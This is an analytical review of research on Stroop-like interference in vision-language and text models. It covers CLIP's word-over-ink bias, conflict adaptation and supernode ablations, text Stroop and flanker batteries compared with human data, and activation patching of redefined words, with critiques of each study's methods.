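Accuracy scores show that a printed word can override a colour, but not where in the model this happens. Two studies combine Stroop tests with measurements of the models' internal activity. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues trace the bias to how an image encoder represents words and colours. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Xiaoyang Hu looks for internal units that respond to conflict between a word and its ink colour.

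### Matching coloured words to captions

Teker and colleagues printed ten common colour words in each of ten ink colours, making 100 images, 10 congruent and 90 incongruent. They first tested CLIP and the newer SigLIP-2, two contrastive models, which match images to captions.

A contrastive model turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. It scores how well an image embedding *f* fits a caption embedding *g* by their cosine similarity, *f*·*g* / (‖*f*‖‖*g*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Teker and colleagues gave each image ten captions of the form "The text is written in red color" and took the best-fitting caption as the model's answer. In a separate pass, they used captions of the form "The text says RED".

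Both models got every congruent image right. On the 90 incongruent images, CLIP picked the right word 88 times but the right ink colour only 18 times. SigLIP-2 picked the right word every time and the right ink colour 5 times. Random guessing would get 9 ink colours right, so SigLIP-2's score suggests that the word led it to choose the wrong caption.

CLIP receives no instruction, so its errors can't come from misunderstanding one. For the same reason, they aren't quite Stroop interference. The caption "The text is written in red color" contains the word "red", and CLIP may match it to a picture of the letters RED just because both contain that word.

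### Larger, fainter and meaningless letters

Teker and colleagues changed the lettering to test whether the bias comes from a strong visual signal from the letters. The table shows whether CLIP's answer matched the word or the ink on the 90 incongruent images. It leaves out the ten congruent images because the published percentages for size and typeface add up to 110, evidently from counting those images as matches for both the word and the ink.

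| Lettering | Word | Ink |
|---|---|---|
| 48 point | 87 | 3 |
| 72 point | 85 | 5 |
| 90 point | 79 | 11 |
| 108 point | 67 | 23 |
| Narrow typeface | 87 | 3 |
| Medium contrast | 75 | 15 |
| Low contrast | 61 | 29 |
| Same colour as the background | 0 | 90 |

Larger letters made the word less dominant, though a stronger signal should do the opposite. This is probably because words at 108 points ran off the edge of the picture. Some long words may also have done so at 90 points, the standard size, since a narrow typeface made the word prevail as often as it did at 48 points. The size test therefore seems to measure legibility more than signal strength. Contrast had a clearer effect, but even faint words prevailed over the ink colour about two-thirds of the time.

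SigLIP-2 was insensitive to size and typeface. Its results for contrast are hard to interpret because it still favoured the printed word in a third of cases when the letters were the same colour as the background and therefore invisible.

Teker and colleagues also replaced the colour words with nonsense strings such as GRIV. CLIP then chose the caption naming the ink colour in about 78 percent of 500 images, which they take as evidence that the word's colour meaning matters. But CLIP always chose "zarp" as the colour when a caption included it, and no caption included GRIV, so the bias may require only that a caption repeat the printed letters, whatever they mean.

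The bias is also weaker in more natural pictures. For ten generated images, including a green STOP sign and a red traffic light labelled GO, CLIP's choice followed the word in five and the colour or symbol in the other five.

### How CLIP represents words and colours

To find the source of the bias, Teker and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of plain colour patches, grey words and coloured words. Within each set, they measured the dissimilarity of every pair of images as one minus their cosine similarity. These dissimilarities changed much more between colour patches and coloured words than between grey words and coloured words. They conclude that the word is the more prominent feature. But changing a colour patch to a coloured word also replaces a whole field of colour with thin strokes on a white background.

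Their second test edited the embeddings directly. For each word and each ink, they averaged the embeddings of the images with that feature, keeping only the entries that varied little among those images. To change red to blue in an embedding *E*, they subtracted the average for red and added the one for blue:

*E*′ = *E* − *μ*(red) + *μ*(blue)

An edit succeeded if *E*′ fitted the caption for blue better than the one for red. Edits to the word succeeded for every pair of colours, while edits to the ink succeeded for 36.7 percent. The vectors for words were about twice as long as those for inks (6.36 against 2.99). The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79, so swapping one for another changed the embedding little.

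The paper describes this method in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the average for red ink is taken over every word printed in red, but in an appendix it is taken over congruent images only. Red ink always comes with the word RED in congruent images, so the averages for the ink colour and the word would have been identical. They clearly weren't, so the main text is more likely to be right.

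The embedding may contain colour information even though the ink vectors are short. CLIP matched the ink perfectly once the letters had disappeared. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate how far the ink can be edited if colour information is spread across many entries.

These results show the imbalance in the encoder's final output but not which parts of the encoder produce it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that some of CLIP's attention heads, the units that carry out self-attention in parallel, deal mostly with letters and others mostly with visual meaning. Redirecting the letter heads' attention away from patches containing text improved accuracy by up to 46.9 percent on pictures with misleading words added and reduced it by less than 1 percent on ordinary pictures.

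That is good evidence that particular attention heads let written words override objects. It would be a poor remedy for Stroop interference, though, because the patches that contain the letters also contain the ink colour.

The encoder doesn't determine the final answer either. The generative model LLaVA uses a larger version of CLIP's encoder, yet when Teker and colleagues asked about the colour, it was the only model to name the ink colour more often than the word. LLaVA's language model receives separate image tokens, so it may be able to use colour information that has little influence on CLIP's single embedding.

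### "What color is the word in this image?"

Teker and colleagues tested this on five generative models, all from 2024 or earlier. LLaVA named only the ink on 54.4 percent of incongruent images, and InstructBLIP on 28.9 percent. Kosmos-2 never named the ink. BLIP-2 named both the word and the ink on 31.1 percent, in answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red". GIT sometimes named the word and sometimes the ink, and in 18.9 percent of its answers it named neither.

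The researchers deliberately made the question ambiguous, so it could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. They compare this with the ambiguity people experience in the classic task, but Stroop's students knew they had to name the ink and found it hard to do. The scoring also contradicts the design, because it treats the ink as the correct answer on the grounds that the question "explicitly asks" for it.

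If the question is read as asking about the word rather than the ink, "blue" is a correct answer to the word BLUE in red ink. BLIP-2's longer answers are correct under both readings and show no confusion between word and ink colour. Kosmos-2 may describe text whatever the question.

The results for these five models could reflect either interference or a different reading of the question. Including neutral words would have helped distinguish the two. A model that says "blue" for LAMP in blue ink evidently takes the question to be about ink, so if it also says "red" for RED in blue ink, that is much better evidence of interference. Asking people the same ambiguous question would also show how often they answer with the word.

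The sixth model, Qwen2-VL-7B, got explicit instructions. When the instruction told it to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, it was right on 31.1 percent of incongruent images. A shorter question about "the ink color of the text" raised this to 60.0 percent. Teker and colleagues then tried nine wordings, including that shorter question again. Six of them show the range:

| Main part of the instruction | Ink named |
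|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

These whole-number scores appear to cover all 100 images. If so, accuracy on the incongruent images alone was lower, by about eight percentage points for the worst wording.

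Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word draws attention to it, and that the most specific instructions work best. Neither idea fits all the results. "Ink color only" is entirely specific and doesn't mention the word, but it had the lowest score, and the question with the highest score doesn't contain the word "ink".

The low scores can't come from an ambiguous question, because "State the ink color of the letters" has only one sensible reading. This makes them better evidence of interference than any result from the other five models. But the score of 97 percent shows that Qwen2-VL can resolve nearly all of these conflicts. Rewording the prompt changed the score by more than 70 points on the same pictures, so a score from a single prompt is a poor measure of how susceptible a model is to interference from the word.

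Another inconsistency is that an appendix lists ink scores of only 13 percent for Qwen2-VL and 12 percent for LLaVA, far below the main results, without linking them to a prompt that would explain the difference. The broad finding that wording matters still holds, but the exact ranking of the models may be unreliable.

### Conflict adaptation in people

Hu tested whether one conflict changes how a model handles the next. People show less interference after an incongruent item, an effect called conflict adaptation or the congruency sequence effect. *Strategic attention to memory* credits Gratton and colleagues with first reporting it, in a flanker task.

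The closest human comparison is *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0* (Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014), in which 24 students named the ink colour of single words, using the six colours that Hu later used. Interference, the extra time taken on incongruent words compared with congruent ones, was 121 milliseconds after a congruent word and 99 after an incongruent one. The difference in error rates fell from 3.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

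Botvinick and colleagues attribute the effect to conflict monitoring. Their model measures the conflict on each item and activates task demand units in proportion to that conflict before the next item. These units are like those in Cohen and colleagues' network. Other explanations rely on memory. People may respond differently when a word or colour repeats, or they may learn which ink usually goes with which word.

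The effect remained when Duthoo and colleagues excluded repetitions and paired each word equally often with its own colour and with one other colour. Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion after combining 311 experiments in *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect*. The standardised effect size was 1.28 in experiments with repetitions and 0.95 in those that controlled for both memory explanations.

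Conflict adaptation is a change in the gap between congruent and incongruent items, so incongruent items alone can't establish it. The averages that Duthoo and colleagues report imply that their students were slightly slower on incongruent items after another incongruent item (about 740 milliseconds) than after a congruent one (about 730). The gap shrank because congruent items slowed down more, from about 609 milliseconds after a congruent item to 641 after an incongruent one. Algom and Chajut also emphasise that congruent items are usually faster after other congruent items, and they think this casts doubt on the conflict-monitoring explanation.

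### Two coloured words in one picture

Hu showed models pictures of two coloured words, side by side or one above the other. In the system prompt, the instructions that precede the rest of the input, Hu told them to name both ink colours in order, in exactly two words, and not to read the words in the picture. These instructions remove the ambiguity that affects most of Teker and colleagues' generative tests.

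The two words never shared a colour, either as ink or as meaning. With six colours, this allows the following sequences for each arrangement:

| First word | Second word | Number of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | Congruent | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Congruent | Incongruent | 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 |
| Incongruent | Congruent | 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 |
| Incongruent | Incongruent | 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 |

The measure was the log probability the model gave to the token for the correct second colour. It is closer to zero when the model is more confident of the right answer.

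Hu tested 13 open models from four families. Twelve assigned a higher log probability to the correct colour of an incongruent second word when the first word was also incongruent, and the arrangement made no meaningful difference. The other model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, showed the reverse. It and the 32-billion-parameter version got every answer right, so Hu suspects the task was too easy to reveal an effect in the largest model.

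The design rules out the usual memory explanations, because no colour repeats between the two words and a model that sees each picture separately can't learn from one picture which inks go with which words in the next. The models also did better on the pictures with two incongruent words, even though these contain more competing colour names and should be harder.

But Hu's main test compares only incongruent second words. By this test, the students in Duthoo and colleagues' study would show conflict adaptation in their error rates, which fell from about 4.3 to 2.6 percent on incongruent items, but not in their reaction times. Showing the human effect in the models would require comparing the performance gap between congruent and incongruent second words after each type of first word.

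Another, simpler explanation for the improvement is that conflict may clarify the task, as Hu acknowledges. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits both word reading and colour naming, but if the ink is blue, the answer "blue" fits only colour naming. A model continuing from its own first answer therefore has better evidence of what to do next when word and ink conflict. The same process may have made Patel and colleagues' mixed lists so hard.

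Giving the model a few worked examples before each picture would test this. The examples would make the task equally clear in every condition, so any remaining advantage would be harder to attribute to clarification of the task. That advantage would still be compatible with the falling accuracy on Patel and colleagues' long lists.

### Disabling the units linked to conflict

Hu analysed the internals of InternVL3.5-4B with a transcoder, which approximates the computation in a layer using a large set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Hu then grouped features that tended to be active together across layers into "supernodes".

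The ink colour red and the printed word RED each had one supernode in the early layers and another in the late layers, with some features in common. The word had more features in the early layers and the colour had more in the late ones. Hu compares the early difference to the way people read more automatically than they name colours. But the number of features is weak evidence for this, because it doesn't measure how strongly they affect the answer. The transcoders also came from the language model that InternVL is based on, before training on images changed its weights.

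To find features linked to conflict, Hu compared pictures with an incongruent first word to pictures with a congruent one, always with an incongruent second word. A supernode in layers 24 and 25 was more active after an incongruent first word. Setting its features to zero greatly increased errors on the second word:

| Picture type | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent, then incongruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
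| Incongruent, then incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Disabling the supernode had little effect when the second word was congruent. This looks like selective damage to conflict resolution, but the same pattern would appear if the model could now only read the word and not identify the colour.

With the supernode's features disabled, the model also often answered "ink", a word from its instructions that it had never given as an answer before. The features were active in many unrelated contexts and had no clear interpretation, so disabling them may have disrupted the model's ability to follow the instruction in general. Disabling a random group of equally active features in the same layers would show how much of the damage was specific to this supernode.

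An early abstract of *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* called the supernode "causally necessary for conflict resolution". The later version rightly drops the phrase, since the damaged model still answered about 41 percent of incongruent words correctly when they followed a congruent word and 79 percent when they followed an incongruent one.

The results are even less clear about adaptation. If the supernode produced the benefit of a previous conflict, disabling it should remove that benefit. Instead, the difference in errors between the two types of picture grew from 15 to 38 percentage points, although the ratio fell from seven times as many errors to about three times as many. The supernode evidently helps the model give the right colour, but its role in the improvement from one word to the next remains uncertain.

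Research on related conflicts gives some support for internal conflict signals. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* reports that a linear classifier can detect conflicting inputs from activity in the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OV-7B. The attention patterns linked to detecting a conflict differ from those linked to resolving it, so a unit that responds to conflict need not be the one that resolves it. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that mediate between what a picture shows and what the model has learned about the world. Intervening in these heads let them steer the model towards its stored knowledge. Steering an answer in a chosen direction is stronger evidence about how a conflict is resolved than an increase in errors, because many kinds of damage could cause errors.

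### Two words compared with two trials

Duthoo and colleagues' students saw one word at a time and waited a second after the experimenter had recorded their answer before the next appeared, so they couldn't begin to process the second word until they had dealt with the first. When a vision-language model is given one of Hu's pictures, it has both words in its input from the start, and information can pass between them before it answers.

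The pictures are closer to Stroop's original sheets, which showed all the words at once. *eStroop* distinguishes such versions from serial ones, which show one item at a time and let researchers measure each response and sequence effects precisely.

The model names the first colour before the second. Anything that carries over to the second answer must come from the picture, the instruction or the first answer, all of which remain available to the model. Some experiments suggest that conflict adaptation in people fades as the gap between items grows, but the passage of time alone doesn't change a model's input.

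Showing each word in its own picture, in successive turns of a conversation, would make a closer comparison. The model would respond to the first word before receiving the second, so the second couldn't affect its first answer. The experimenter could also insert unrelated text between the turns to test whether the effect weakens with distance.

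## A Stroop test in text alone, with human results for comparison

All the experiments so far used pictures, so a wrong answer could come from an error in recognising colour. A text version removes that possibility because the prompt names the ink colour. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave such a version to 54 language models and compared their answers with those of 521 people who had done the ordinary task with coloured words. CogBattery adapts 13 psychological tasks to text, including two other common tests of whether someone can resist a wrong response, the flanker and go/no-go tasks.

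### How the ink colour becomes a word

Hou and colleagues replace the ink with a colour label. The only sample prompt in their paper is for a memory task, but a Stroop item of this kind would read roughly as follows:

> The word is RED. The ink colour is blue. What is the ink colour?

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a text Stroop test of the same form, in which the prompt states a word and its ink colour and the model has to report the ink.

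All 54 models have open weights, and they come from 23 families, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, lists 55 models, from SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters to Mixtral 8x22B with 141 billion. The newest models on that list date from 2025. Each model gave one answer per step in a fixed format, at temperature zero, so it always picked its most probable token. Invalid answers counted as wrong.

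The human results come from the Self-Regulation Ontology, a large study of self-control whose data are public. Hou and colleagues replayed its trial sequences to the models, so the models got the same combinations of word and colour as the people. But the people saw real ink colours, and no human took the text version.

### Accuracy and word intrusions

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on congruent items | 92.6% | 97.6% |
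| Correct on incongruent items | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Word intrusions on incongruent items | 37.6% | 4.2% |
| Other errors on incongruent items | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Share of incongruent errors that are word intrusions | 84% | 56% |

The models' accuracy is 37.1 percentage points lower on incongruent items than on congruent ones, and people's is 5.1 points lower. The last two rows are calculated from the others. The models get 44.5 percent of incongruent items wrong, and 37.6 / 44.5 is about 84 percent. For people, it is 4.2 / 7.5, or 56 percent.

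Errors other than word intrusions make up 7.4 percent of the models' answers on congruent items, where word intrusions are impossible, and 6.9 percent on incongruent ones. So almost the whole drop in accuracy on incongruent items consists of answers that name the word.

The human share of 56 percent may be close to chance. If the task used three colours, as many computer versions do, a random wrong answer would match the word half the time, so many of the human errors could be ordinary slips. The models' 84 percent is well above that level, but word intrusions are easy to produce in a text item. The description may contain only two colour names, in which case a model that copies the wrong one gives the distracting word.

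A model that picked one of the two named colours at random would get 100 percent on congruent items and 50 percent on incongruent ones. The models' actual averages are close to this, at 92.6 and 55.5 percent. When the models name either the ink or the word on an incongruent item, they choose the ink about 60 percent of the time, while people choose it about 96 percent of the time. On average, then, the models are bad at telling which of the two colours the question is about, but they don't prefer the word.

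That is only true of the average, though. The same figures could come from a group in which some models read out nearly every word and the rest nearly always name the ink color correctly. That would be a very different finding, and checking for it requires the scores of individual models.

### Families, size and the figure .089

Models in one family share much of their design and training data, so seven sizes of Qwen2.5 are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Hou and colleagues therefore also checked the Stroop result across families. This check guards against a family with many models dominating the average. It is less useful for judging the effect of size, because most families listed in the paper's first version have no model with 27 billion parameters or more.

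Larger models make far fewer word intrusions. Hou and colleagues report that the intrusion rate across all 54 models is 33.4 percentage points above the human rate of 4.2 percent. For models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference is 8.9 points (given as .089), which puts their intrusion rate at about 13 percent.

Only four of the nine large models gave the word more often than people did. If .089 is a plain average of the nine differences, those four must exceed the human rate by at least 20 percentage points on average. The remaining 45 models would have to give the word on roughly 42 percent of incongruent items.

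I would not, therefore, describe the headline result as a fact about language models in general.

The result applies mostly to small models, and five of the nine large models do as well as people by this measure. Luo and colleagues also found less interference in larger models when the Stroop items were pictures.

Hou and colleagues separately analyse the models that meet a minimum standard on the easy items, to exclude those that can't do a task at all. In the Stroop test, the easy items are the congruent ones, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass these by just reading the words. Neutral items would be a better way to screen the models.

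### An earlier version with no interference

In the first version of the paper, which called the battery CogArena, Hou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about text, that automatic conflict between colours and words "does not survive text Stroop". The models tested averaged 92 percent on a text Stroop task, and only 7 of 20 did better on congruent items, as humans do.

This is much less surprising given the sample item, which contains no colours. It states that the word "ONE" appears 7 times, prints a row of ONEs, and asks how many times the word appears, so the model can copy the 7 without counting. The current version, with colour labels, is a much better test. The change from almost no interference to 37 points shows how much the result depends on the way an experimenter translates the task into text.

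The first version also gave 100 Stroop pictures to vision-language models. Five of them answered in a usable form, and all five got every congruent picture right. On incongruent pictures, accuracy was 96 percent for MiniCPM-V, 84 for Qwen2.5-VL, 82 for Llama 3.2 Vision, 74 for Gemma 3 and zero for LLaVA-7B, which apparently read out the word every time. The other four scored well above the 55.5 percent that the text models later averaged. Naming the ink colour in the prompt therefore doesn't necessarily make the task easy, though the difference may arise because many of the text models are much smaller.

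### Two words in competition

The text version has no visible color to name, so a wrong answer is a failure to connect each word with its role in the description.

Asking for the word instead of the ink would show whether anything like the human asymmetry remains. If a model makes as many errors on both questions, it is confusing the two roles, and the word interferes no more than the ink does. The experimenter should also swap the order of the two statements, since a model might tend to answer with whichever colour comes first or last.

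The human comparison has a related problem, because people in the original study had to respond quickly to coloured words, while the text version has no time limit. A person with unlimited time to read "the ink colour is blue" would probably almost never answer "red". The human score of 92.5 percent is therefore likely to be too low a standard for this version, and the models' real disadvantage may be larger than the table shows. The text version also does not measure delay, so it can show that models make more errors than people, but not whether the interference is of the same kind.

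### Holding back a response or picking the wrong item

If the models are generally weak at holding back responses, they should struggle in other tasks too. The first version included a flanker task that, like Luo and colleagues', asks for the centre letter of a row. In it, 18 of 20 models did worse, as people do, when the surrounding letters differed from the centre letter, so interference in text is not limited to colour words.

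The go/no-go task comes closer to testing only the ability to hold back a response. In the first version, the model answers GO to items of clothing and NO-GO to furniture. People who have to respond to most items form a habit of responding and find it hard to stop. But a model that classifies "chair" correctly, with no time pressure, has no response to hold back, and Hou and colleagues say that the text version reduces to following an explicit rule. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a model that always answers GO would score 84 percent if 84 percent of the items call for GO, as the first version appears to report.

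The N-back, a memory task in the current version, points to a different weakness. Like people, models respond more often to lures, which match an item from the wrong earlier position, than to control items. But they also make far more false alarms than people on ordinary items that match nothing relevant, so their problem is broader than difficulty with lures.

The results across tasks don't support a single faculty of restraint either. If there were one, a model's Stroop, flanker and go/no-go scores should predict each other better than they predict its scores on unrelated tasks. In the current version, the psychological groupings have no reliable advantage over random groupings of the same size. The first version also tested a prompt that had the model rehearse the rule, which was meant to help with all three control tasks. Compared with a neutral prompt, it improved scores on those tasks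 by only 0.4 percentage points more than on the others (confidence interval −4.1 to 4.9). This is weak evidence because the Stroop task was then the flawed counting version, but it doesn't support the idea of a shared weakness that a reminder could fix.

### A second flanker test

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder flanker task but no Stroop task. The model receives 5 to 11 letters and must answer "A" if the middle one is X or C, and "L" if it is V or B. The surrounding letters correspond to the same answer as the middle one in XXCXX, but to the other answer in BBCBB. The researchers tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families with 30 variations of the prompt, which guards against the large effects of wording that Teker and colleagues found.

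The models got between 40 and 60 percent of incongruent rows right, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people in published studies that used different items. Guessing between the two possible answers would also get about half of these rows right, but Llama-3.1-8B wasn't guessing on every row, because it got 94.4 percent of congruent rows right and 47.1 percent of incongruent ones. As in the text Stroop task, these scores are close to those of a model that chooses at random between the two answers suggested by the input, which would get 100 percent of congruent rows right, since both answers are the same, and 50 percent of incongruent ones.

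Finding the middle of a row may be a large part of the difficulty. A person sees the middle letter at a glance, while a language model has to work out its position in a sequence. One model's written reasoning included doubt about whether the middle letter was really "the third in the sequence". Picking the wrong letter would lower accuracy only on incongruent rows, because in congruent rows every letter leads to the right answer.

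Models did much better when they reasoned before answering. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason scored 91.0 percent on incongruent rows, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rose from 63.8 to 98.5 percent. The reasoning was equally long for congruent and incongruent rows, so its length didn't work as a substitute for reaction time in this test.

De Langis and colleagues also gave the models a card-sorting task in which the correct rule changes without warning. People who fail to suppress the old rule keep applying it. Under the basic instructions, the models got 12 to 41 percent correct, against 77 percent for healthy adults. But only 2 to 9 percent of their responses followed the old rule, compared with 12 percent for people. Most of the models' errors came from never settling on a rule, so low scores on a test of executive function can have little to do with inhibition.

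On the flanker task, the models did show one effect that resembles human hesitation. Even when they answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability when the surrounding letters were incongruent than when they were congruent.

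## A familiar word given a new meaning: interference that accuracy does not show

Another text-only experiment mainly measures the drop in probability that de Langis and colleagues found even when models answered correctly. In *Priors Persist Through Suppression*, Wang (2026) tested language models on familiar words with temporary new meanings, as can happen in a contract or a software manual. In the running example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. Wang counts "forest" as the correct answer and calls it the target. The distractor is "hospital", which the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests.

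In Hou and colleagues' text Stroop task, a model could err by copying the wrong colour name from the prompt. Here the prompt contains "forest" but not "hospital", so copying gives the right answer. A model that answered "hospital" would be relying on an association from its training, like a model that calls a red frog green.

The choice of target is slightly odd, because if "doctor" means "forest", the natural related word is "tree". But Wang compares only the probabilities of "forest" and "hospital", so a model that gives "tree" a higher probability is not penalized.

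### A neutral word with the same two answers

For the control, Wang replaces "doctor" with a neutral word such as "class" in both the definition and the question, and again compares "forest" with "hospital". "Forest" and "hospital" may not be equally common, but this is true in both prompts, so it can't explain a difference between them. Wang averages over six neutral words for each item.

The neutral items in the colour task work the same way. A congruent item would define "doctor" as "hospital". Wang includes no congruent items, so interference here always means a loss compared with neutral words.

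The neutral words are an imperfect baseline because people often use many of them, such as "item", "label" and "symbol", as placeholders. A model may therefore follow "label means forest" more readily than "doctor means forest" even if the association between "doctor" and hospitals has no effect. Defining "guitar" as "forest" would be a useful second control, because "guitar" has a firm meaning but doesn't suggest hospitals.

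### The margin between the two answers

Hu's two-word picture task used the log probability of the correct answer. Wang also subtracts the log probability of the distractor, which gives the margin *S*:

*S* = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and a margin of *S* means that the target is e^*S* times as probable as the distractor. Interference, written Δ, is the average margin with neutral words minus the margin with the familiar word. The following numbers are invented to show how it works:

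| Word defined as "forest" | P("forest") | P("hospital") | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| class (neutral) | 0.90 | 0.01 | ln 90 = 4.50 |
| doctor (conflict) | 0.70 | 0.20 | ln 3.5 = 1.25 |

"Forest" is the most probable answer in both conditions, so accuracy is perfect. However, it drops from 90 times as probable as "hospital" to only 3.5 times as probable, an interference of 4.50 − 1.25 = 3.25 nats.

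Wang's real numbers for this item are more extreme. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the average margin is 16.64 nats with neutral words and 8.03 with "doctor". The interference of 8.61 nats is more than three times the model's average. With "doctor", "forest" is still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", compared with about 17 million times with neutral words. The probability of answering "hospital" is therefore at most about 0.03 percent, so the model has almost no risk of making the predicted error despite the very strong interference.

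### How large the effect is, and how often the answer changes

Wang tested 11 open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo and Mistral families. Each model received 176 redefinitions in four wordings, or 704 prompts with a familiar word. Average interference per model ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. The overall average was about 2.2 nats, which divides the ratio of the target's probability to the distractor's by about nine.

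| Type of redefinition | Example (distractor) | Average interference | Cases with a smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | small means big (tiny) | 1.16 | 70% |
| Arbitrary | doctor means forest (hospital) | 3.97 | 92% |
| One of several meanings | jaguar means car (animal) | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical term | port means socket (harbor) | 2.54 | 84% |

Opposites most closely resemble the colour task, but they show the least interference. Wang suspects this is due to the wording, since these prompts ask for a synonym and the others ask for a related word. The familiar word may also help the target, because "small" makes both "tiny" and "big" more likely. The same applies to some items with several meanings, such as "Python" defined as "programming", which is hardly a new meaning.

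The last column counts every case in which the margin shrank, however slightly, so it is not an error rate. Wang doesn't report how often the answer changed, although this would only require counting the prompts on which the distractor became more probable than the target.

The average interference doesn't show whether an override will fail, because that also depends on the starting margin. A loss of 2.2 nats reduces odds of 9,000 to 1 to 1,000 to 1, which leaves the answer unchanged, but it turns odds of 3 to 1 into 1 to 3, which changes the answer. Wang claims in the abstract that the strength of the usual meaning predicts "which overrides fail", but the results only support a prediction about how much the margin shrinks.

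Wang tested that prediction by asking each model, without a glossary, for a word related to "doctor" and measuring how strongly it preferred "hospital" to "forest". After adjustment for word frequency, prompt wording and other influences, each extra nat of preference came with 0.114 nats more interference. This increase was between 0.15 and 0.20 nats for three of the types but indistinguishable from zero for opposites.

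This is decent evidence that the usual meaning causes part of the interference. A general reluctance to redefine familiar words would not obviously make the effect grow with the preference for "hospital". But Wang overstates the effect's size by saying that its predicted values span the whole observed range of interference. The preferences vary by a little over 20 nats, which at 0.114 nats of interference per nat of preference accounts for a difference of about 2.3 nats, while the interference for "doctor" alone is 8.61 nats.

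### Copying internal states from one prompt to another

Wang also used activation patching to look for where the margin is lost inside the models. This technique copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another and measures how the output changes. It is more precise than Hu's method of disabling a component because it can change one property of the input and leave the rest alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of copying states from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in", which finds the parts that handle the landmark but not the parts that recognise a sentence about a location.

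For a redefinition such as "small means big", the procedure is:

1. Give the model a neutral prompt, such as "item means big", and save the list of numbers that each layer holds for each token.
2. Give it the conflict prompt, "small means big", and record the smaller margin.
3. Run the conflict prompt again, but at one layer replace the numbers for chosen tokens with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish their work and measure the margin again.

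Wang scores the result with a formula from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

*R* = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

If the invented margins of 4.50 and 1.25 came from such a test and patching raised the lower one to 3.85, *R* would be 2.60 / 3.25 = 0.8, meaning patching would have restored 80 percent of the lost margin. A negative *R* means the patch made the margin even smaller.

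Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying states from the neutral run into the conflict run tests whether those states are enough to restore the margin, while copying the other way tests whether the margin depends on them. Wang copied only from the neutral run into the conflict run, so the results can't show that the margin depends on any particular state.

### What brought the margin back

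Wang patched five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using opposites in a single wording. Each model was tested on up to 32 items that had shown interference, which excluded "doctor" and "forest". The patches covered three tokens: the word being defined ("small"), its new meaning ("big") and the defined word where the question repeats it. IT marks the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions.

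| Model | *R*, all three tokens | *R*, best two tokens | *R*, new meaning from another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-IT | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 |

Patching all three tokens restored almost the whole margin. This is not very surprising, because the two prompts differ only in the defined word and its repetition. Replacing those two tokens at the start would turn the conflict prompt into the neutral one.

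A few layers later, information about "small" has reached the tokens after it, including "big", so it makes sense that also patching "big" helps. In three of the models, the results come from layer 2 or 3, where the patch is still close to replacing the input. The results for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and Qwen2.5-1.5B-IT at layer 15 are more informative because those layers are roughly halfway through each model.

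Wang had picked the layer at which the three-token patch worked best, so its advantage over two tokens could have been luck. To check, Wang split each model's items into two groups 200 times, chose the layer and the tokens using one group, and measured the advantage on the other. The average advantage was between 0.11 and 0.39, and it was positive in 83 to 100 percent of the splits, but the 95 percent intervals for the two instruction-tuned models include zero. The held-out items were also opposites in the same wording, so the test does not show that the finding extends to other redefinitions.

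For the last column of the table, Wang took the state for the new meaning from a different item, for example one in which "hot" means "cold". Recovery fell in all 142 cases. But this swap usually also removes the information that the answer is "big", so "big" would become less likely anyway. Wang acknowledges that a cleaner test would take the state from another item with the same new meaning.

According to the abstract, the repair works by protecting the target "rather than by silencing the prior", meaning the usual association. The detailed results don't quite support that contrast. When Wang patched all three tokens in Gemma-2-2B, the target's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) rose by only 0.17, while the distractor's fell by 3.72, so nearly all of the regained margin came from the drop in the distractor's logit.

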